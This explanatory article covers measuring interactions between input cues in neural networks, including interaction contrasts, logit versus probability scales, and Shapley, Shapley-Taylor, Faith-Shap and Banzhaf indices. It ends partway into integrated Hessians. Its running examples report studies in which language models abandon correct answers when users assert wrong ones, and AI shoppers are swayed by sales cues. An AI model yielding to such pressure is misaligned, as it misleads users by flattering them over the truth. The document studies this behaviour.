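# Measuring how two cues interact in a neural network's decisions: Shapley interaction indices, integrated Hessians and functional ANOVA

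## What does it mean for two changes to interact in a model's decision?

In statistics, two factors interact when their joint effect on an outcome differs from the sum of their separate effects. Likewise, two features of a neural network's input interact when changing both shifts the output by a different amount than the sum of the shifts from changing each alone. In a network that rates film reviews, for example, "not" and "good" each affect the rating, but adding their separate effects would not predict the effect of "not good". Researchers measure interactions to learn how a network combines pieces of information and, with large language models, how several elements of a prompt act together.

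Much of this work relies on three families of tools. Shapley interaction indices come from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide what a group produces among its members. Integrated Hessians come from calculus and use the network's gradients, the rates at which its output changes as its inputs change. Functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) comes from statistics. The three compute rather different things, but each is based on a comparison of four numbers, and many of the difficulties already arise in that comparison.

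### Four outputs and one contrast

Suppose a language model has answered a multiple-choice question correctly, and the user then names a different, wrong option. Does the model switch? Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026), in *AfriSyCo*, ran this test on seven open-weight models with questions in six African languages, and varied two cues in the user's follow-up message. A cue here is any element of the prompt that an experimenter can switch on or off. One cue was assertion: the message either offered the wrong option as a candidate or stated that it was correct. The other was an instruction to check the question independently before answering. They tried all four combinations on the same 1,415 cases, in three different wordings, and counted how often the model moved to the wrong option:

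| | No instruction to verify | Instruction to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong option offered as a candidate | 54.1% | 26.8% |
| Wrong option stated to be correct | 74.7% | 67.0% |

Without the instruction to verify, assertion adds 20.5 percentage points to the switching rate. With the instruction, it adds 40.2. The gap between those two effects, 19.7 points, is the interaction contrast. (Small mismatches with the table come from rounding.) Write p₀₀ for the output with neither cue, p₁₀ and p₀₁ for the outputs with one cue alone, and p₁₁ for the output with both. Then

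interaction contrast = p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀

*Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (Thompson and Zhao, 2023) shows that a contrast of zero means the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects or, equivalently, that each cue has the same effect whether or not the other is present.

The formula is symmetric in the two cues, so it doesn't show which one modifies the other. Awuni and colleagues stress that the instruction to verify nearly doubles the effect of assertion. One could equally say that assertion cancels most of the benefit of the instruction, which lowers switching by about 27 points when the user suggests an answer but only about 8 when the user insists on it. Both descriptions refer to the same 19.7-point interaction. The second is arguably more useful to people writing prompts, since the instruction lowered switching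 in both cases in this experiment.

Suppose a model accepts a wrong answer 10% of the time with neither cue, 30% of the time when the user claims to be an expert, and 25% of the time when the user claims that a textbook agrees. Separately, the cues raise the rate by 20 and 15 percentage points, so if their effects add, the rate with both cues is 45%.

| Case | Neither | Expert only | Textbook only | Both | Contrast |
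|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 10% | 30% | 25% | 45% | 0 |
| Synergistic | 10% | 30% | 25% | 70% | +25 points |
| Redundant | 10% | 30% | 25% | 32% | −13 points |

One might expect redundancy if both cues indicate roughly the same thing, that the user has good authority, so that the second adds little once the first is present. The labels "redundancy" and "synergy" fit cues that push in the same direction. In the African-language experiment the cues push in opposite directions, and the positive contrast means that one cue weakens the other's effect, which few people would call synergy.

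### Why scores for single cues miss it

The three made-up cases have the same values in their first three cells and differ only in the fourth. Testing the cues one at a time, however carefully, therefore cannot determine the value in the fourth cell.

XOR ("exclusive or") is an extreme case. Its output is 1 when exactly one of two cues is on, and 0 when both or neither are on, so the contrast is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. A single score per cue summarises this function poorly. Switching on the first cue raises the output by 1 if the second is off and lowers it by 1 if the second is on, so its average effect is zero, the same as for a cue the network ignores. Testing each cue alone gives +1 and +1, which shows that the cues matter, but adding these effects predicts an output of 2 for both together, and the true output is 0.

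Attribution methods, which divide a network's output on an input among that input's features, have the same problem. Many of them have a property called efficiency, which means that the scores add up to the output on the input minus the output on a baseline, a reference input with every feature absent. For XOR with both cues on, that difference is 0 − 0 = 0. The two cues play identical roles, so a method that treats them alike must give each a score of zero. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) demonstrates this on a neural network that computes XOR. Integrated gradients, a standard attribution method, gave identical scores to the input with both cues on and the input with both cues off. The paper's interaction score distinguished the two inputs, because it was negative when both cues were on.

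### The contrast depends on the output

So far the output has been a probability. Networks usually arrive at a probability by way of a logit, the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A logit of 0 is a probability of one half, and a logit of −4 is a probability of about 2%. Take two cues that each add exactly 2 to the logit, whatever else is in the prompt. On the logit scale their contrast is always zero. In probability it depends on where the model starts:

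| Starting logit | Neither cue | One cue | Both cues | Contrast in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 | +0.28 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | −0.28 |

The curve that turns logits into probabilities is flat where the probability is near 0 or 1 and steep in between. Starting from a logit of −4, the first cue moves the model along the flat part and the second moves it up the steep part, so the pair looks synergistic. Starting from a logit of 0, the first cue produces most of the possible increase in probability, so the pair looks redundant. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on statistical models of changing social networks, calls an interaction "mechanical" if it comes purely from the curve and "conceptual" if it is present before the curve is applied.

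A yes-or-no decision can show an interaction even when the cues add perfectly in the logit. Suppose the model outputs yes whenever the logit is above zero, the logit starts at −3, and each cue adds 2. Either cue alone gives −1, a no, and both give +1, a yes. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the contrast is +1, as large as it would be if the network had learned to require both cues. Scores for single features also depend on which output is explained. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) works through a model whose log-odds are a sum of two features. A feature's score for the log-odds does not depend on the other feature, but its score for the probability or the decision does.

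This also applies outside neural networks. Thompson and Zhao use well-known data on lung-cancer deaths among workers. The death rate per 100,000 was 11.3 for workers who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, 121.0 for smokers who did not work with asbestos, 54.6 for non-smoking asbestos workers, and 601.9 for asbestos workers who smoked. The contrast is 437.6 deaths per 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about 214 to 661. A logistic regression, which works in log-odds, finds no evidence of an interaction in the same data (P = 0.958). Smoking multiplies the risk by about 11, asbestos by about 5, and the two together by 53, which is close to the product.

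Ceilings can also hide differences in how strongly cues affect AI agents. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) studied language models that choose between two matched products, one of which carries a sales cue such as a claim to be the best-seller. In each of six cue conditions, the models chose the cued product at least 95% of the time at equal prices. Yet the price increase that cancelled the cue's effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, so the choice rates had hidden most of the difference in strength. A ceiling can also distort an interaction contrast. If the starting rate is 50% and each of two cues alone raises it to 97%, additive effects would require a rate of 144% with both cues. Since the rate cannot exceed 100%, the contrast can be no higher than −44 points, however the model combines the cues.

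An interaction on the probability scale may be an artefact. *Beyond Additivity* (2025) argues that in many applications, apparent non-additivity reflects a distortion of the measured output rather than genuine joint logic in the model. For language models, there is some evidence that the logit is the more natural scale on which to look for joint logic. *Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) found that in 16 models, a plain sum of the effects of many small prompt cues predicted the log-odds of an answer fairly well on new prompts, with a median R² (the share of variance explained) of about 0.75. That leaves room for interactions, and the additivity is not universal. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (An, Song and colleagues, 2026) found interactions near zero on log-odds in open Qwen3 models but several clearly negative ones in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Thompson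 and Zhao, however, report a consensus among epidemiologists that absolute risk matters most for public health, because each extra death counts the same whatever the shape of the curve. The probability scale is likewise appropriate for someone who wants to know how many more users will get a wrong answer, so the choice of scale depends on the question.

Some interactions remain on every scale. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) calls an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive, and points out that reversals are never removable. XOR is a reversal because each cue raises the output when the other is absent and lowers it when the other is present, and stretching or squeezing the scale cannot change that. The African-language result contains no reversal, so its interaction would vanish on some scale, but it does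 not vanish on the logit scale. The four pooled rates have log-odds of 0.16 (neither cue), 1.08 (assertion only), −1.00 (verification only) and 0.71 (both), which gives a contrast of about +0.80.

Reports of an interaction should always state the scale and give the contrast on both the logit and the probability. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) do this well in *Beyond Context Length*, where they tested whether longer documents hurt language models more when the evidence for the answer is scattered through the text. Increasing document length from the 25th to the 75th percentile lowered the score by 1.13 points when the evidence was close together and by 2.01 points when it was spread out, a difference of −0.88 points. The interaction term in their logistic model also differed reliably from zero, so the logistic curve alone does not explain the result. Reports should also say when the two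 scales disagree and include the four cells, so that readers can recompute the contrast on any scale they choose.

### More than two cues

Real prompts contain more than two things that an experimenter could switch off, so researchers use terms from game theory to describe them. A player is anything that can be present or absent, such as a word, a sentence of the system prompt, or a component inside the network. A coalition is a set of players that are present while the rest are absent. The value function assigns a number to every coalition, usually the model's output when only those players are present.

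Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, write the contrast in this language. For two players i and j, and a coalition T that contains neither of them, it is

δᵢⱼF(T) = F(T ∪ {i, j}) − F(T ∪ {i}) − F(T ∪ {j}) + F(T)

where F is the value function. This is the earlier formula with T switched on in all four cells. T is the context, the state of all the cues other than the two under study. The value function also settles two matters that are easy to overlook. One is which output to record, so the choice between logit and probability is part of its definition. The other is what it means for a player to be absent. Dhamdhere and colleagues replace a missing feature with a stand-in, such as a word outside the network's vocabulary or the feature's average over the training data, and this choice of baseline can change the answer.

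The contrast between two cues can depend on the context, meaning which of the other cues are present. A pair among n cues has 2ⁿ⁻² contexts, which is one context for two cues, two for three and 256 for ten. For example, if a model's logit starts at −4 and each of four cues adds 2, the contrast of the first two cues in probability is +0.28 when the other two are off, zero when only one of them is on, and −0.28 when both are on. The unweighted average over the four contexts is zero. This matches the logit, where the contrast is zero in every context, but it matches the probability in only two of the four.

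Contexts also vary in practice. Awuni and colleagues' three wordings of the follow-up message gave contrasts of 19.9, 16.5 and 22.7 points. These are fairly steady compared with the average effect of assertion, which ranged from 20.1 to 42.5 points across the same wordings.

### One input or many

A contrast can also be local, describing a single input, or global, describing a distribution of inputs. A local contrast helps explain why a model gave in on a particular question, while a global one measures how strongly assertion and verification interact across questions in general. The 19.7 points are a global figure, averaged over 1,415 cases. For a single model, question and wording, each cell is 1 if the model chose the wrong option and 0 if it did not, so the contrast can only be a whole number between −2 and +2.

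Averaging is only one way to get a global measure from local interactions, and it lets opposite signs cancel. If two cues have a contrast of +0.3 on half of the questions and −0.3 on the other half, the average is zero even though the cues interact on every question. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, describe the alternatives as different value functions. Their local game assigns each coalition of features the model's prediction for one input, restricted to those features. Their global sensitivity game uses the variance of that restricted prediction across the data, so effects of opposite sign no longer cancel. Their global risk game uses the model's average error instead of the variance, and measures how far features help each other make the prediction accurate.

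The three families of tools use these contrasts differently. A Shapley interaction index averages a pair's contrasts over every context, with weights that differ from one index to another. Integrated Hessians move gradually from the baseline to the actual input instead of switching each change on or off. Along the way, they accumulate the mixed second derivative of the output, which is what the contrast becomes when both changes are very small. Functional ANOVA writes the whole function as a sum of a constant, a term for each input, a term for each pair, and so on. To get a pair's term, it averages the function over the remaining inputs, then subtracts the constant and the two single-input terms.

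## How do Shapley interaction indices turn many contexts into one number?

With two cues there is only one context, and every index in this family equals the interaction contrast. With more cues, a pair has a separate contrast in every context, and an interaction index is a rule for averaging them. Researchers mostly use four such rules, and two of them can give the same pair in the same model scores with opposite signs.

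### From one player to two

All four rules were developed from scores for single players. The best known is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. The players join the group one at a time, and each player's credit is the change in the value function when it joins. A player's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible joining orders.

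In the made-up redundant pair from the previous section, the expert claim adds 20 points if it comes first and 7 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 13.5 points. The textbook claim adds 15 or 2, so its value is 8.5. The two values add up to the full 22-point rise, but each includes half of the −13-point contrast, which can't be recovered from the values alone.

To score a pair, researchers replace the change from adding one player with the contrast δᵢⱼF(T), which they call a discrete derivative. Every index below then has the same form,

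score(i, j) = Σ w(t) · δᵢⱼF(T), summed over all contexts T,

where t is the number of players in T and w(t) is a weight. The indices differ only in w(t). In the table, n is the total number of players, and the last column adds up the weights for each context size when there are four cues.

| Index | Weight on each context of size t | Total weight on contexts of size 0, 1 and 2 (four cues) |
|---|---|---|
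| Shapley interaction index | t!(n−t−2)! / (n−1)! | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2·t!(n−t−1)! / n! | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 |
| Faith-Shap | 6·(t+1)!(n−t−1)! / (n+1)! | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 1 / 2ⁿ⁻² | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |

The Shapley interaction index is the oldest of the four that build on Shapley's idea. The game theorist Guillermo Owen defined it for pairs in 1972, and other researchers rediscovered it about twenty years later. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal recount this history in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*. To picture how the index weights contexts, we can treat the two players as one and put the pair in a random order with everyone else. The context is the set of players who come before the pair. Since the pair is equally likely to land in any position, every context size gets the same total weight.

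The Shapley-Taylor index, proposed by Dhamdhere and colleagues, keeps the two players separate in the random order and uses the players that come before both of them as the context. On average, this context contains a third of the other players, compared with half for the remaining three indices, so Shapley-Taylor gives more weight to contexts in which few other players are switched on.

All four rules can also be described as the expected contrast when each of the other cues is switched on independently with the same probability x. They differ in how they choose x. The Shapley interaction index draws x uniformly between 0 and 1. Shapley-Taylor favors small values, with density 2(1−x), and Faith-Shap favors middle values, with density 6x(1−x). Banzhaf fixes x at one half. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) sets out these formulas side by side.

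Some rules use a single context instead of an average. If all the weight goes to the empty context, the score is the pair's Möbius coefficient, the part of the output that appears only when both cues are present. (Fumagalli and colleagues show that Möbius coefficients are closely related to the terms of functional ANOVA.) If all the weight goes to the full context, the score is the contrast with every other cue present. Experimenters often use one of these extremes without naming it. Someone who adds two cues to a bare prompt measures the Möbius coefficient, and someone who deletes two sentences from a finished system prompt measures the full-context contrast.

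### Banzhaf and the factorial experiment

The Banzhaf index gives every context the same weight, so it is the most familiar of the four to anyone trained in experimental design. A balanced two-level factorial experiment runs every combination of cues equally often. To estimate the interaction between two cues, the experimenter averages the outcomes in each of four groups (both cues on, only the first, only the second, neither), then adds the averages for "both" and "neither" and subtracts the other two. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025), a paper on fast algorithms for tree models, defines the Banzhaf pair score the same way.

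The match holds up to a constant factor that depends on how the analyst codes the cues. The interaction equals the contrast if the analyst codes each cue as 0 or 1. Many textbooks on experimental design use −1 and +1 instead, which makes the fitted coefficient a quarter of the contrast, so the 19.7 points from the African-language experiment would become 4.9. The 19.7 is an equal-weight average over the three wordings of the follow-up message.

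Equal weights suit an experiment in which the experimenter chose all the combinations, but they suit real use less well if some cues are rare. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) generalises the index by giving each player its own probability of being present. If only 5% of users claim that a textbook agrees with them, an experimenter measuring how two other cues interact in practice could give contexts with that claim a total weight of 5% instead of 50%.

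### The axioms, and why they run out

Game theorists usually justify a score by listing properties that it ought to have, which they call axioms, and proving that only one score has them all. Four axioms single out the Shapley value, and each has a version for pairs:

- Linearity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.
- Symmetry: players that do the same thing in every coalition get the same scores.
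- Dummy: a player that adds the same fixed amount to every coalition gets that amount as its own score and zero in every pair.
- Efficiency: the scores of all the players and all the pairs add up to the output with everyone present minus the output with everyone absent.

Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, showed that any index satisfying the linearity, symmetry and dummy axioms is a weighted sum of contrasts, with weights that depend only on the size of the context. This explains why all the indices look so alike. The three axioms don't determine the weights, even when efficiency is added.

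To see why, consider an all-or-nothing function, whose output is 1 when every cue in some group is present and 0 otherwise. Any value function is a weighted sum of all-or-nothing functions (the weights are the Möbius coefficients), so by linearity it is enough to decide the scores for these. Take a group of three cues. By the dummy axiom, cues outside the group get nothing. By symmetry, the three single cues share one score, a, and the three pairs share another, b. Efficiency then requires

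3a + 3b = 1

which is one equation with two unknowns. If only single cues had scores, the equation would be 3a = 1 and the answer would be the Shapley value, 1/3. With pairs in play there are infinitely many solutions. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that one can even apply the Shapley value to itself, which sets a equal to b and gives 1/6 to every cue and every pair.

Each camp settles the matter by adding a requirement. Under the recursive axiom, a pair's score must equal player i's score when j is always present minus i's score when j is always absent. In the all-or-nothing function of three cues, fixing j as present leaves a two-cue function in which i scores 1/2, and fixing j as absent leaves a function that is always zero, in which i scores 0, so b = 1/2. Roubens and Grabisch used this axiom for both the Shapley and the Banzhaf interaction index.

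Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced the interaction-distribution axiom, under which an interaction among many cues cannot contribute to the scores of single cues. This sets a = 0, and efficiency then gives b = 1/3. Tsai and colleagues require the scores to be the best least-squares approximation to the value function, for some choice of weights on the coalitions. Together with the four ordinary axioms, this faithfulness requirement gives b = 1/2 and a = −1/6.

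| Index | Linearity, symmetry, dummy | Efficiency | Recursive | Interaction distribution | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Shapley-Taylor | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Faith-Shap | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Banzhaf interaction | yes | no | yes | no | no |

The Banzhaf index also satisfies 2-efficiency, which means that if two players are merged into one, the merged player's score is the sum of the two original scores. The Faith-Banzhaf variant has the same pair scores but different single-cue scores, chosen so that all the scores together give the best least-squares fit when all coalitions are weighted equally. An ordinary regression with single-cue and pair terms, fitted to a balanced factorial experiment, produces exactly these scores. Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020) argue on similar grounds for explaining models with a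 generalised Banzhaf index, which they justify both from axioms and as a polynomial approximation to the model.

### Should the scores add up?

Dhamdhere and colleagues argue mainly from efficiency, the requirement that scores add up to the change in output. Without it, they argue, the sizes of the scores become hard to interpret. Their example is a function of n cues whose output is 1 when all the cues are present and 0 otherwise. Shapley-Taylor divides that 1 equally among the pairs, while the Shapley interaction index gives each pair 1/(n−1), which adds up to n/2. For ten cues, the pair scores total 5, five times the change in output. For majority functions, whose output is 1 when at least half the cues are present, the sum of the Shapley interaction scores over groups of all sizes grows in magnitude without limit as the number of cues rises, and alternates between positive and negative,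 although the output never exceeds 1.

This objection is fair if you read the scores as shares of an output, but weaker if you read each score separately. Fujimoto and colleagues justify the Shapley interaction index differently. They replace the recursive axiom, which they regard as technical and tailor-made, with a condition about partnerships. A partnership is a group of players who have no effect until all of them are present, and its interaction score must equal the value of a single player who stands in for the group. In the three-cue all-or-nothing function, any two cues form a partnership. If one player replaces them, two players remain, each worth 1/2. On this reading, each score of 1/2 is the value of one merged pair. The three mergers can't all be made at once, so the three scores need not add up to the output.

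Tsai and colleagues accept efficiency but object to how Shapley-Taylor achieves it. A single cue's Shapley-Taylor score is its effect when every other cue is absent, whatever it does in larger coalitions. Everything the single scores miss is assigned to the pair scores, which can then describe the model badly. Their alternative, Faith-Shap, predicts the model's output for a coalition by adding the scores of all the cues and pairs present. It chooses the scores that minimise the weighted squared error of this prediction, with the constraint that the prediction be exact when all cues are present and when none are. This constraint is the efficiency axiom. Every other coalition, with s of the n cues present, gets a weight proportional to 1/[C(n, s)·s·(n−s)], where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. The same weights produce the ordinary Shapley value when the formula contains only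 single cues.

This gives Faith-Shap a drawback similar to the fault Dhamdhere and colleagues found in its rival. For the all-or-nothing function of ten cues, each Faith-Shap pair score is 6/110, and the 45 pair scores total about 2.45. The single-cue scores must therefore be negative, about −0.15 each, to bring the sum back to 1, even though no cue ever lowers the output. The negative scores make sense as coefficients in a fitted formula, but they would mislead a reader who took them as effects.

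### Two models with three cues

The differences are easiest to see in models small enough to check by hand. In the first, which comes from Dhamdhere and colleagues, three cues each add 1 to the output, and all three together add a further amount c:

F = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃

where each x is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if not. For any pair, the contrast is 0 when the third cue is absent and c when it is present. Shapley-Taylor puts weights of 2/3 and 1/3 on these two contexts and gives c/3. The other three put 1/2 on each and give c/2.

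The second model acts (output 1) when at least two of the three cues are present, and otherwise does nothing (output 0). When the third cue is absent, the pair triggers action but neither cue alone does, so the contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. When the third cue is present, adding either cue is enough to trigger action, so the contrast is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Weighting the two contrasts equally gives 0, and Shapley-Taylor's weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

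| Index | Three-way product: pair | Three-way product: single cue | Two of three: pair | Two of three: single cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction (with the Shapley value for single cues) | c/2 | 1 + c/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Shapley-Taylor | c/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | c/2 | 1 − c/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf interaction (with the Banzhaf value for single cues) | c/2 | 1 + c/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

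In the first model, Shapley-Taylor gives the tidiest answer, with a score of 1 for each cue alone and c shared among the three pairs. The Shapley interaction index has no separate score for a cue's own effect beyond its Shapley value, so Dhamdhere and colleagues construct one by subtracting half of each of the cue's pair scores from its Shapley value. They print the result as 1 − c/3 and conclude that it turns negative when c is larger than 3, but their definition gives 1 − c/6, which turns negative only when c exceeds 6. The Shapley value is 1 + c/3, and half of each of the cue's two pair scores, c/2 in total, is subtracted from it. Three single scores of 1 − c/6 and three pair scores of c/2 add up to the full output, 3 + c, whereas single scores of 1 − c/3 would give a total of only 3 + c/2. The corrected score is identical to Faith-Shap's, so their complaint about wrong signs applies to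 Faith-Shap as well.

Dhamdhere and colleagues regard the zero in the second model as a defect, because a rule that requires two cues depends entirely on interaction. Fujimoto and colleagues warn that a zero means only that there is no simultaneous interaction on average, not that interaction is absent. Dhamdhere and colleagues also find it odd that the Shapley interaction score for all three cues together is −2. This score is the change in a pair's contrast when the third cue is added, and here the contrast falls from +1 to −1.

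Faith-Shap's pair score of zero can also be defended as part of a best fit. Its scores predict an output of 1/3 with one cue and 2/3 with two, where the true values are 0 and 1. Shapley-Taylor's scores predict 0 and 1/3. The total squared error over the six coalitions of one or two cues is 2/3 for Faith-Shap and 4/3 for Shapley-Taylor. Faith-Shap's straight line, with no pair terms, therefore better summarises how the output rises with the number of cues. Neither method describes the rule itself well, and no score that stops at pairs could.

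With five cues, the equal treatment of the three "other" indices no longer holds. Suppose the model acts when at least m of the five cues are present. The pair contrast is then +1 in contexts with m − 2 other cues present, −1 in contexts with m − 1, and 0 in all others.

| Rule | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 of 5 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.25 |
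| At least 3 of 5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| At least 4 of 5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

A model that needs only two of five cues will usually have enough without a given pair, so the cues mostly substitute for each other. A model that needs four will usually need both. Faith-Shap and Banzhaf give these two cases opposite signs. The Shapley interaction index gives zero for all three rules and Shapley-Taylor gives 0.1 for all three, so an experimenter couldn't use either to identify which kind of model was under test. This seems a strong reason to prefer Banzhaf or Faith-Shap for decisions with a threshold, which are common in agents that either act or don't.

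### The eleven-player example

Tsai and colleagues show the same contrast in a larger example. Eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two. Each person who takes part adds 1 unit to the payoff, and each pair lowers it by p units on average, because two people may fail to cooperate. The payoff for a group of s people is therefore s − p·s(s−1)/2, or zero if s is 0 or 1. They argue that a good index should give each person about 1 and each pair about −p.

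| Index | Pair, p = 0.1 | Pair, p = 0.2 | Single, p = 0.1 | Single, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction | 0 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.091 | −0.191 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Banzhaf interaction | −0.113 | −0.213 | 0.51 | 0.009 |

This pattern arises because a pair's contrast is 2 − p when nobody else is present, −1 − p when one other person is, and −p in every larger context. So each index equals −p plus a contribution from the two smallest context sizes, the only ones where the requirement for two people matters. That contribution is +0.2 for Shapley-Taylor, +0.1 for the Shapley interaction index, about +0.009 for Faith-Shap and about −0.014 for Banzhaf. When p is 0.1, the Shapley-Taylor score is positive, although two people get in each other's way in all but one of the 512 contexts.

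When p is 0.2, the payoff with all eleven people present is zero, the same as with nobody. All the Shapley-Taylor scores, for people and pairs, are then zero too, yet any group of two to ten people has a positive payoff. With five people the true payoff is 3. Adding up the relevant scores predicts 2.86 under Faith-Shap, 0 under Shapley-Taylor, −1 under the Shapley interaction index and about −2.1 under Banzhaf. The comparison is a little unfair to the last two, since their scores for single people were never meant to be added to scores for pairs. Faith-Banzhaf, whose scores are meant to be added, keeps Banzhaf's pair scores and raises the single scores to 1.08.

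The example suits Faith-Shap because the intuition behind the example is about typical groups, which have several people. Faith-Shap is badly wrong about a person working alone, who earns nothing but gets a score of 0.95. Someone studying prompts that rarely contain more than two or three cues might reasonably care most about the contexts that Faith-Shap gives less weight. In such prompts, the need for two people would matter more than the friction between them.

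In a companion example with the opposite pattern, a family decides how many wind turbines to build. Each additional turbine costs less than the one before, so members who join should help each other. But the family already owns one turbine, which lets the first member join for free. Calculated from the stated costs, the pair contrast is about −4.2 with nobody else involved, about +2.6 with one other member, and slightly positive with more. Faith-Shap gives +0.07 and Banzhaf +0.09, while the Shapley interaction index gives −0.12 and Shapley-Taylor −0.29. The sign again depends on how much weight the index gives the smallest contexts.

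In real language models, the indices have detected interactions that a reader would expect. Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-Shap to a version of the language model BERT trained to rate film reviews. In "I have Never forgot this movie", the words "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but the pair had a strongly positive one, 0.818. In another review, "only" and "good" each had a positive score, but the pair had a score of −0.375. Dhamdhere and colleagues applied Shapley-Taylor to a different review classifier and found that the interaction for the negation in "won't be disappointed" amounted to 0.778 of the total change in the score. These examples don't help much in choosing between the indices, because any of the four would probably detect a negation.

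Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores depend on the maximum group size the analyst chooses to score. If triples are scored in the three-way product, both indices give c to the triple and zero to every pair, while the Shapley interaction and Banzhaf scores for pairs stay at c/2. A report of a pair score should therefore state the index and the maximum group size. Exact scores require the model's output for every coalition, which means 32,768 outputs for a 15-word sentence. For longer inputs, researchers estimate the scores from a sample of coalitions, using methods such as those in *SHAP-IQ*, by Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, or *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026).

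### Breaking the average up by context size

Listing the contrasts without averaging them avoids the choice of weights. The full list is too long when there are many cues, but one can average the contrasts separately for each context size. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, call the result a multi-order interaction, where the order is the number of other cues present. The Shapley interaction index is the plain average of these numbers over all the sizes, and the other three indices are weighted averages of the same numbers.

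For the rule that needs two of three cues, the breakdown by group size is +1 and −1, which is more informative than a single 0. For the eleven-player task with p = 0.1, it is 1.9, −1.1, and then −0.1 eight times. These values show a strong interaction that changes sign in small groups and a mild, steady conflict in large ones. In the four-cue example of the previous section, where the effects add in the logit, the breakdown in probability falls steadily from +0.28 to −0.28. Three of the indices average this to zero, and Shapley-Taylor gives about +0.09.

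Deng and colleagues used the breakdown to compare networks. For each context size, they took the absolute value of every pair's average contrast, averaged these values over pairs and inputs, and plotted the result against context size. The curve was U-shaped in image classifiers, vision transformers, networks for 3D point clouds, four language models including BERT, and small networks for tabular data. Interactions were strong when fewer than about 10% or more than about 90% of the other features were present and weak around the middle, a pattern they call the interaction bottleneck. It appeared by the tenth pass through the training data and then persisted.

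Their explanation is that there are few very small or very large contexts and many of middle size. With 20 features, a pair has one context of size 0 and 48,620 contexts of size 9. The training signals from these contexts point in different directions and largely cancel, so the network learns middle-order interactions slowly. They derive a learning strength that falls with the square root of the number of contexts, and it matches the observed curves if they assume the network uses far fewer effective features than the input contains. They then trained networks with an extra loss term that encouraged or penalised interactions of chosen orders. Networks pushed towards low orders generalised better and were more robust to adversarial inputs, while those pushed towards high orders fitted the training data better.

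The same U shape could also come from cancellation, because the absolute value is taken after averaging over contexts. If the contrasts in mid-sized contexts were as large as elsewhere but had mixed signs, they would cancel in the average, and the cancellation would be more complete with more contexts. Middle-order interactions could therefore be strong but inconsistent and still look weak. Taking the absolute value of each contrast before averaging, or reporting the spread of contrasts at each context size, would distinguish this case from weak interactions.

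Whichever explanation is right, the pattern affects the choice of index. With 20 cues, Banzhaf puts about 76% of its weight on contexts of 7 to 11 other cues, close to the bottom of the U, and almost none on contexts of 0 or 1. Shapley-Taylor puts about 19% of its weight on contexts of 0 or 1. The same pair in the same network could therefore have a sizeable Shapley-Taylor score and a Banzhaf score near zero, and both would be correct averages. Breaking the scores down by context size shows why they differ, but each size's figure is still an average, and contexts of the same size can have contrasts of opposite sign.

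## How do integrated Hessians measure interaction from a network's gradients?

Integrated Hessians extend Integrated Gradients, an attribution method for single features that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017. They bring the features in gradually and use the network's gradients along the way, whereas every index in the previous section treats a feature as either present or absent.

Integrated Gradients starts at the baseline x′ and moves in a straight line to the actual input x, changing every feature at the same pace. It takes the gradient for feature i at each point on the line, averages these gradients and multiplies the average by the feature's total change:

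φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the line covered so far. The feature scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, which is the same as efficiency. For f = x₁x₂, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the gradient for x₁ is the current value of x₂. This rises steadily from 0 to 1 and averages 1/2, so x₁ scores 1/2, and by symmetry so does x₂.

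### Applying the method to its own output

The score φᵢ is itself a function of the input, so Integrated Gradients can explain it too. Janizek and colleagues define the interaction score Γᵢⱼ as feature j's share of feature i's score. For two different features this works out as

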